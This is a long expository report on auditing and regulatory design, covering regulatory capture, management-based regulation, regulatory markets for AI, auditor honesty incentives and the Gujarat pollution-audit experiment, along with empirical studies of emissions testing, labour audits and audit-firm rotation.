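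Ayres and Braithwaite also propose enforced self-regulation. Each company writes safety rules to suit its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, but breaking the rules is an offence that the state can punish. These rules can be more specific than rules written for all companies, and the company can update them faster. Managers might pressure the compliance staff, so the head of compliance would have a legal duty to tell the regulator whenever managers overruled them. Boeing's authorised representatives had no comparable duty to report the ten-second simulator test.

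### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. This usually happens without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, meet the same managers for years and may want to work for those companies later.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries have more reason than the public to influence regulators. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and save ten million customers $20 each. Customers would gain $200 million and companies would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company has enough at stake to hire lobbyists and lawyers, while hardly any customer will spend an afternoon supporting a rule that saves them $20.

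Responsive regulation makes capture more likely because it asks officials to build friendly relationships with companies. In his summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite concedes that business money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. Ayres and Braithwaite want a public interest group, such as a trade union in a factory or an association of patients, to have access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. An official who let the company off too lightly would then have to justify it to a group with the same information.

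The group could also be captured, or be so hostile that it blocks sensible compromises. To address this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role. Confidential material is a harder problem. A union can safely read about noise levels in a factory, but few governments would let several competing groups read about a reactor's defences or the gaps in a safeguard against biological weapons.

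Ayres and Braithwaite think some capture is desirable. An inspector who overlooks a harmless breach so that the company will willingly fix a dangerous one may do more good than an inspector who enforces every rule. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell a sensible bargain from a corrupt one. The sudden improvement in the PCAOB's inspection results is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

### Regulating how a company manages its risks

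All this assumes that the regulator can tell whether a company is complying, which is difficult when the rule concerns something that rarely happens. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer dealt with this problem in a 2003 article on management-based regulation. They noted that a government can intervene when a company plans its work, when it does the work, or when the results appear. For a factory that cooks chicken, the government could require a written plan for finding and controlling hazards, prescribe a cooking temperature, or limit the bacteria in the finished meat.

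Which of these is best depends mainly on whether the regulator can measure the results at a reasonable cost and how similar the companies are.

| | Similar companies | Very different companies |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure results | Prescribe the method or set the result | Set the result |
| The regulator cannot measure results | Prescribe the method | Require a plan and check that the company follows it |

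Chemical plants belong in the bottom right. They use different processes, so one prescribed method won't suit them all, and a badly run plant can go decades without a major accident.

The main objection to requiring plans is that a company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer accept that regulators have to check, but planning may help by itself, because it makes managers look for problems that are cheap to fix. Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plan. In 2007 Lori Bennear compared American factories in states with and without such planning rules and found that releases of toxic chemicals fell more where the rules applied. The effect seemed to fade after about six years. Perhaps managers first made the changes that saved money and then ran out of them. If so, planning rules will do much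 less to reduce risks that are expensive to address and fall mostly on outsiders.

### Putting someone in the middle

In 2017, Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal proposed a simple model of how regulators get help with work such as reading plans and visiting factories. In the model, a regulator (R) acts on a target (T) through an intermediary (I). The intermediary can be an audit firm, a charity that sets fair-trade standards or another public agency. It may have staff, expertise or access that the regulator lacks, and it can tell the regulator which rules are not working.

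Almost every body in the earlier sections fits this description, including classification societies, notified bodies and INPO. The PCAOB is an intermediary that supervises other intermediaries. This breadth is the model's main weakness, because a model that fits everything doesn't predict much. Its defenders can say that it shows where to look for trouble. In the PIP case, for example, it highlights that TÜV did a job for European governments under a contract with the manufacturer, and that the courts took years to decide what TÜV owed patients.

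Lesley McAllister's 2012 article on third-party verification examines programmes in which an agency requires companies to hire an approved private verifier and then relies on the verifier's findings. An agency with 20 inspectors can cover thousands of sites this way, and the companies pay for the verification. The agency's job changes from inspecting companies to approving and supervising verifiers.

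Critics reply that the verifier will want repeat business, and that proper supervision may use up the savings. To address the first problem in its greenhouse gas programme, California accredits the verifiers, reviews their work, and bars companies from keeping the same one for more than six years in a row. The federal Environmental Protection Agency considered private verifiers for the greenhouse gas reports it collects in 2009, but decided to check the reports itself, partly with software that flags odd figures. If the evidence is a set of standard numbers, a small agency may not need an intermediary.

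### Regulatory markets

Verifiers usually apply rules that somebody else wrote. In a regulatory market, private bodies would write the detailed rules too, and compete for customers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed this system for AI, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) updated it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time of the first version and is now at Anthropic, a company that the proposal would regulate.

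It would work like this:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements and monitors its customers. The government can also authorise it to collect fines.
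5. The government measures the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of private regulators that fall short.

The main purpose is to attract money and talented people. An engineer who invents a better way of monitoring self-driving cars could start a business with it, just as the inventor of a better car can now. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would ever build such tools, because governments can't pay competitive salaries and are bad at taking commercial risks. A private regulator could also get licences in many countries, which would save companies from dealing with a different system in each.

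The 2020 version cites credit rating agencies and the 737 MAX as warnings, and two other precedents as more hopeful. The first is legal services in England and Wales, where a public board approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers. The second is medical devices, where five countries, including the United States and Japan, accept a single audit by an approved private firm, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which shows that manufacturers prefer one audit to five. Clark and Hadfield sensibly said it was too early to know whether the audits worked.

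The 2026 version puts more weight on democracy. Hadfield and Clark classify almost all Western AI regulation so far as management-based, with much of the detail left to private standards bodies. Their example is an international standards document on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures of unfairness. Engineers can reasonably decide how to stop a boiler exploding, since everybody wants that. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and elected governments and courts normally settle that question. A regulatory market would return this choice to governments and leave only the methods to private firms.

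Hadfield and Clark also describe how the system could apply to the most advanced AI models. Specialist companies would test whether a model can be made to help with biological weapons. A government's expert group would license the companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model is safe from such misuse, and AI developers would have to hire a licensed company. California's scheme for licensed AI verifiers resembles parts of this proposal. The proposal keeps a role for the state. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes it alongside official registers of advanced models and AI agents. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that some jobs belong only to governments.

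Critics mainly fear that private regulators will compete to be lenient. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that licensed AI assessors would do the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible, because anything more would be bad for business. Clark and Hadfield raised this danger themselves in 2020. They answered that licensed regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on results, since all must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. The government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that cheated.

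This is a good answer if the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, it can count crashes per million miles, and would soon notice if one private regulator's customers crashed more often. But nobody can count the biological attacks that a testing company failed to prevent, and nobody would want to wait for attacks to provide the data. The expert group would have to judge the testers' methods instead, which would put it back in the bottom right of Coglianese and Lazer's table. Competition between private regulators is also unlikely to work well in frontier AI, because few companies build the most advanced models. Hadfield and Clark admit that an industry with only two or three companies could not support several competing regulators. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for self-driving cars or bank lending than for rare disasters at frontier AI companies.

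### Checking what is easy to check

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, was sceptical of auditing. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities since the 1980s. The quality of teaching or medical care is hard to observe, so auditors instead examined the systems that organisations use to check themselves, which produce documents that are convenient to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may produce paperwork for the auditors and carry on as before, or it may change its real work to suit the audit, for instance by publishing more papers because assessors count them. When an audit fails, people tend to blame the particular auditor and demand more audits, and they rarely doubt auditing itself.

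Several of the earlier cases look like this, including TÜV's document checks at PIP and the FAA's checks on delegated work. In AI, Raji and colleagues report that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the recruitment software company HireVue of concentrating on fairness problems that were easier to measure, and giving less attention to privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a civil liberties organisation's method, although the main complaint about the company was how it had obtained its photographs of people's faces.

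Official AI standards can encourage the same drift. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it gets in a test. An auditor could check this quickly, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a dangerous question that isn't in the bank.

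Power gives many examples but few measurements, so it is hard to say how often this happens or whether the audits did some good anyway. Easy checks can also be useful. In 1915, American boiler inspectors found 40 boilers without a pressure gauge, an important fault that was very easy to check for. But an easy check stops being informative once the people being examined know what it is and can pass it without fixing the problem.

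### When honesty pays

Power was mostly concerned with auditors who look at the wrong things. An auditor can also look at the right thing, find a serious problem and not report it. A simple model shows when staying silent would be profitable for the auditor.

Suppose an auditor has found that a client's claim is false. If the auditor says so, there is a chance *q* that this costs it the client, who is worth *F* in future profits. The expected cost of honesty is *q* times *F*. If the auditor approves the claim anyway, there is a chance *p* that somebody discovers this, and the auditor then loses *L* in fines, damages and business from other clients. The expected cost of lying is *p* times *L*. An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth when

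*pL* ≥ *qF*

Suppose a client is worth $10 million and an honest auditor has a 50% chance of losing the client, so honesty costs $5 million on average. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the loss from being caught, *L*, must be at least $100 million, ten times the value of the client.

The usual reforms alter different terms. These figures are only illustrations.

| Reform | What it changes | Example | Loss needed for honesty |
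|---|---|---|---|
| None | | *p* = 5%, *q* = 50%, *F* = $10 million | $100 million |
| Random assignment of auditors | Lowers *q*, because the client cannot choose a replacement | *q* falls to 5% | $10 million |
| Back-checks by a second auditor | Raise *p* | *p* rises to 25% | $20 million |
| Liability to people who relied on the audit | Raises *L* | *L* rises from $20 million to $60 million | Still $100 million |
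| More competition between auditors | Raises *q*, but may lower *F* by cutting fees | *q* rises to 80%, *F* falls to $6 million | $96 million |

Random assignment and back-checks together would cut the necessary loss to $2 million. Researchers tried a similar combination on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Competition has an ambiguous effect, because it makes it easier for a client to leave but also makes the client less profitable to keep.

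An auditor cannot lose more than it has, which limits what liability can do even if a court can in theory make *L* as large as it likes. If the firm in the example is worth $30 million, the chance of discovery must be at least one in six to keep it honest, however large the damages on paper. Its incentive is the same whether its lie would cause $50 million of harm or $50 billion. Insurance could pay the victims, but it would also protect the auditor from the loss and so weaken its incentive to be honest, unless the insurer checked the auditor's work as closely as the Hartford company checked boilers.

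In practice *L* is often much lower than the auditor's whole wealth. Scholl notes that FTX's accountants faced a fine of only $745,000. If that were the only penalty in the example above, lying would be profitable even if discovery were certain. Governments also hesitate to destroy a large audit firm when so few are left. Credit rating agencies are similarly protected, because so many financial rules refer to their ratings that regulators cannot easily withdraw an agency's approval. Delay also weakens the deterrent. At an interest rate of 10%, a loss in ten years would have to be about $259 million to deter as much as a loss of $100 million today.

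The values also have to be those of the person who makes the decision, which may differ from the firm's. Enron's business mattered far more to Andersen's partner in Houston than to the firm as a whole, and all the partners would share the losses from a scandal.

Most auditors presumably also care about telling the truth, so they would lie less often than the model predicts. The model also starts with an auditor who has already found a problem, so it understates the risk of careless auditing. An auditor who doesn't look very hard never has to choose between reporting a problem and hiding it, and can honestly say afterwards that nothing seemed wrong. Penalties therefore have to cover careless misses as well as lies.

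*Both eyes open* (2023) applies game theory to this problem in regulatory markets. If a government paid private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they caught, companies would learn to behave well when regulators were making an effort. Regulators would then catch few companies and earn too little to justify the effort. The paper recommends paying regulators except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. To do this, the government needs back-checks or its own inspectors to find some of the misses.

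### Auditor shopping

So far, the client has stayed with its auditor or left after seeing the report. A client can do better by approaching several auditors and keeping quiet about any refusals. Suppose each auditor independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous product, perhaps through an honest mistake. A company that can ask five in turn has a 41% chance of approval (1 − 0.9⁵), and one that can ask ten has a 65% chance. A company that already knows which auditor is lenient can go straight there. Companies can therefore obtain bad certificates quite reliably even if nine in ten auditors would refuse.

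Shopping for lenient auditors also puts pressure on strict ones. Refusing to certify a dangerous product protects the public if it keeps the product off the market. But if the client will get the certificate from another auditor, the strict auditor loses the fee and the public is no safer. Over time, lenient firms gain clients, and strict ones shrink or relax their standards.

Credit ratings are the standard example. Investors originally paid the agencies for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks whose bonds they rated. By then, regulators had started using ratings to decide which bonds financial institutions could hold. According to Scholl, when someone at an agency doubted that a package of loans deserved the top grade before the 2008 crisis, the bank would take the package to a more compliant agency. Agencies' concern for their reputations should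 have discouraged lenient ratings, but Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that Standard & Poor's, after embarrassing errors, won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its rivals.

The regulations made the problem worse, because many buyers needed a bond with the right grade and had less reason to care whether the grade was accurate. Buyers of electrical goods in Chicago had fire insurers who did care about accuracy. Scholl suspects that some buyers of AI systems would prefer a lenient assessor, since much of the possible harm would fall on other people.

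Random assignment would stop auditor shopping completely, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make regulatory markets inventive. That loss may be only partial, because a government could give more of the randomly assigned work to auditors whose findings hold up in back-checks, so that they would compete to be accurate.

A milder remedy is to let companies choose their auditor but make them disclose every auditor they approached and what each one found. Companies sometimes have good reasons to switch, such as high fees or an auditor's mistake, and this rule would still let them get a second opinion. The rule would work only if auditors had to report their refusals directly to the regulator, since a company shopping for a certificate can't be relied on to disclose them.

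## Experiments on what makes auditors report truthfully

If auditors lie when it pays, assigning them to plants at random and back-checking their work should make them more honest. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried both on auditors who measure factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) compares these auditors with others who still worked for whichever plant hired them.

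### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited for about a day three times a year. The auditor measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

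The court had anticipated the conflict of interest, so auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

These safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The board reviewed the audits mostly as a formality, and the industry had gone to court to end them, arguing that the board didn't act on them.

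Audit prices were also too low for auditors to have taken all the required measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid an average of 24,000, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

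### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these private audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
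- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

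Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning their auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

The limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit.

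| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

In the old system, the auditors' readings bunched just below the particle limit, but the back-checks did not. If both had bunched there, plants might simply have been saving money by cleaning up just enough to pass. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean, which suggests that they often wrote down a plausible number without measuring anything.

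Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

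### What the plants did

Pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit was 30, and plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191, so a typical plant in that group would still have been far over the limit.

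Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because an honest report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of serious punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times.

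The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

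About 30% of plants filed no audit report in either system in the first year, and most of those plants went unpunished. Honest auditing does little good if the plants with the most to hide can skip it.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail on their own. For example, with back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were paid more but not monitored, they could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant.

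Bonuses for accuracy are a partial exception, since they started a year later than the other changes. Reported pollution in the new system fell gradually during the first year, probably because plants were getting cleaner. When the bonuses began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the old system. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest even though they already had random assignment, flat fees and back-checks.

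But the researchers did not choose at random who got the bonuses, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, 27 audit firms worked in the new system in the second year, up from 18 in the first. Also, the jump is in what auditors reported, and the old system had no first-year back-checks to compare it with.

The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began checking plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a visit reported more accurately at their other plants in that system, presumably because they realised that someone might check those too.

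Governments that want to adopt only some of the changes can't tell which ones mattered. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat eventually modified its own scheme in response to the study. India issued its national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar those with financial, family or consulting ties to a project. But the rules leave payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India. Duflo and colleagues had argued that random assignment would not be enough unless the fee also covered the cost of the audit.

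Even the full package has been tested for only two years. Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which seems a serious risk if the same few colleges check the same few firms for decades.

### Extra inspections

The team also tested the alternative of sending more government inspectors. They hired recently retired board staff and roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but the plants became only slightly more compliant (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

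In 2013 the team had blamed the weak effect on the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. By 2018 they thought the main problem was that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The board's inspectors found more extreme violators when they chose where to go than when visits were random. Half of the plants got less than one of these discretionary visits a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The team estimated that a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

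That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the random visits did little. Random inspections have worked better elsewhere. In the United States, they reduced serious workplace injuries and illnesses by 9% over the following five years, according to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The paper also estimates that inspecting better-chosen workplaces would have prevented 66% more injuries.

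Randomization improved the audits in Gujarat but not the inspections. Random assignment keeps plants from choosing their own auditors, but random inspections keep the regulator from using what it usually knows about which plants to check. Duflo and colleagues found, however, that the Gujarat board had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More honest audits could supply some of that information.

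### Bias that auditors do not notice

An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, but other auditors may sincerely believe a conclusion that suits their client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called this "moral seduction" and argued that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

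Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on whether conflicts of interest bias judgment. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer, such as when to count a sale as revenue. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

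The effect was modest, at about one extra approval in every twelve cases, and the study was small, so the evidence against chance was only moderate (*p* = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the client, but not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment may have understated the bias, because no real client was waiting for an answer and no fee depended on it. The participants also had reasons to be careful, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

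The other two experiments used members of the public, mostly in their twenties. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They read about a company that was for sale, and the advisers advised their clients on its value. Each adviser then gave the experimenters a private estimate, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel's figure was $14 million.

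In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

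Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the advisers, offering either a flat fee, a payment tied to the sale price, or the chance of future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates, and neither did whether they had met the client. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of side and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The results are therefore too weak to support the researchers' suggestion that working for one side matters more than money.

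The advisers had also started out helping one side of a negotiation, which an auditor isn't supposed to do, and a $3 bonus gave them little reason to reconsider. But they had nothing to gain from giving a biased private estimate, so the gap is hard to explain as deliberate lying.

In Gujarat, however, changing the incentives made a large difference, probably because a pollution reading leaves little room for judgement. An auditor who measures 300 milligrams can't sincerely believe it was 140. Auditors can much more easily favour a client without realising it when they judge what a company is worth or whether a risk is acceptable. Fines and back-checks should work well against invented readings but less well against sincere bias, because auditors who think they are being objective won't expect to be caught. Having someone other than the auditee hire the auditor could help with both.

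### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

An easier remedy is to leave the conflict in place and disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make things worse. People who learn that an adviser is biased generally do not discount the advice enough, and the adviser may exaggerate more. Suppose an adviser overstates a price by $4 when the conflict is secret and by $8 after disclosing it. A buyer who subtracts $2 because of the disclosure is then off by $6 instead of $4.

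Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate more, either because they expect people to discount their advice or because they feel the warning entitles them to. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments that people could trust the advice less yet feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser's interests.

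Researchers disagree about how widely these results apply. In some experiments, feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. This criticism is fair, although Cain co-wrote several of the studies that found harm.

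The social pressure probably matters less for audits, because most investors never meet the auditor. Investors' failure to discount the auditor's opinion enough matters more. They already know that companies pay their auditors, but they can't tell from this which of a hundred clean opinions to doubt, or how much.

### When there is no true value to check

The Gujarat experiment worked because a second engineer could repeat the measurement, as with a boiler's pressure test. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single back-check might make an honest auditor look bad, but these differences should largely average out over many readings. Many safety claims about AI models aren't based on a measurement that can be repeated in this way. A second assessor could rerun the auditor's tests on the same model, which would show whether the auditor had reported the scores honestly but not whether the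 tests were any good.

Researchers can look for bias even when nobody knows the right answer. Moore and colleagues found that auditors were more lenient towards a company that had hired them, and did not need to know the right accounting treatment to show this. A regulator could give the same safety evidence to several assessors, with the company being assessed hiring a random half of them and the regulator hiring the rest. If the company's assessors were consistently more reassuring, that would be evidence of bias.

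## Statistical studies of auditors and certifiers at work

Few governments would let researchers reassign auditors at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, so most of the evidence comes from the records of ordinary audits. These records are plentiful, but they don't show what a different auditor would have reported. Researchers estimate that by looking for comparisons that come close to an experiment, such as one factory audited by two teams or one bond rated by two agencies.

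### Car emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and petrol stations to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. The station could also lose their service and repair work, which can bring in more than $2,000 a year per car.

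The researchers counted how many rivals each station had within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each extra rival, after adjusting for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, each extra rival corresponds to roughly one in 80 failing cars passing instead.

Perhaps busy areas just have better cars or better mechanics. Three further comparisons make this less likely:

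- Some stations test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets self-checks that take many miles of driving to complete. Cars from before the 2001 model year could pass with two incomplete self-checks, and newer ones with only one. Rivals made a clear difference to the older cars' pass rates and almost none to the newer cars'.
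- Owners of luxury cars switch stations less often, and rivals had no clear effect on their pass rates.

Stations choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not claim to prove that competition caused the leniency. But the result for older cars is hard to explain otherwise, because a good mechanic should help a 2001 car about as much as a 2000 one.

The effect of competition is small compared with the total cheating. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. The average New York station had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, which would explain fraudulent passes for only about 2% of the cars that should have failed. This figure understates the effect, since a station with no rival that close still has some a short drive away. Even so, giving each station a local monopoly would probably leave most of the fraud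 in place. The state audited every station at least once in 2010, sometimes undercover, but revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Labour audits of factories

Clothing and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, excessive hours and fire hazards. In 2012, weeks after social auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

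*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not affect the result. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely that the strictest auditors were systematically sent to a factory in its worst years. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

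| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team was all female instead of all male | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed instead of all male | 7% more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
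| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Teams with more experience also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less.

The figure for who paid is less reliable than the others because brands usually decided who would pay, and not at random. Short and colleagues' interviews indicated that a supplier's record did not drive the choice, but interviews are weaker evidence than random assignment. The figure may also understate the problem, because even when the supplier paid, the brand had usually decided that the audit would happen, and the auditing company presumably wanted to keep the brand's business.

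The difference between male and female teams has at least two explanations. Most workers in these industries are women, and auditors said in interviews that female workers talk more openly to other women, so female auditors may find more problems. They may also report minor problems that men leave out of their reports. Nobody inspected the factories again to check which teams' reports were more accurate.

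### Making companies change auditor

In the labour audits, returning auditors recorded slightly fewer violations, which is a modest argument for rotating individual auditors. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found a similar benefit in Chinese financial audits, using unusual data on the corrections that auditors required before a company published its accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the next partner's first year. Departing partners have a reason to be careful, since someone else will soon look through their work.

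The evidence for replacing the whole audit firm is weaker. Italy has required this since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms there spent about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, but the accounts seemed lower in quality in the new firm's first three years than later. All listed Italian companies had to rotate, so the researchers could compare only early years with later ones. They also had to estimate quality from patterns in the accounts.

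A new audit firm needs time to learn how a company works, and it still wants to keep the client for the rest of its term. Gujarat's limit of three years with one auditor did not keep its pollution audits honest. Since 2016, the EU has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions if they invite competing bids. In the United States, the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies, raised the idea of mandatory rotation in 2011 but dropped it after strong opposition from companies and in Congress.

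### Inspecting the auditors

The effect of PCAOB inspections is difficult to measure because every auditor of an American public company is subject to them, which leaves no uninspected domestic group for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found an uninspected group among the auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. These auditors are also subject to inspection, but some governments refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in.

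Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, than auditors in countries that refused inspection. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups did not differ observably before inspections began, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a long-standing difference between the countries. However, something else might have changed in the countries that refused, which included China, where companies were changing quickly.

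One of these measures, whether the auditor warned of a client's possible failure, is also doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common measures with the PCAOB's findings on individual audits. Most of the measures he highlights matched those findings as expected, but audits with the warning were *more* likely to be deficient. Auditors may add the warning to protect themselves when they haven't done enough work.

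The PCAOB gained access to audit firms in China and Hong Kong in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges (Compliance Week, *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*). Researchers can use this change to run Lamoreaux's test again in the other direction. If inspections work, the newly accessible auditors should have improved compared with auditors that were already open to inspection.

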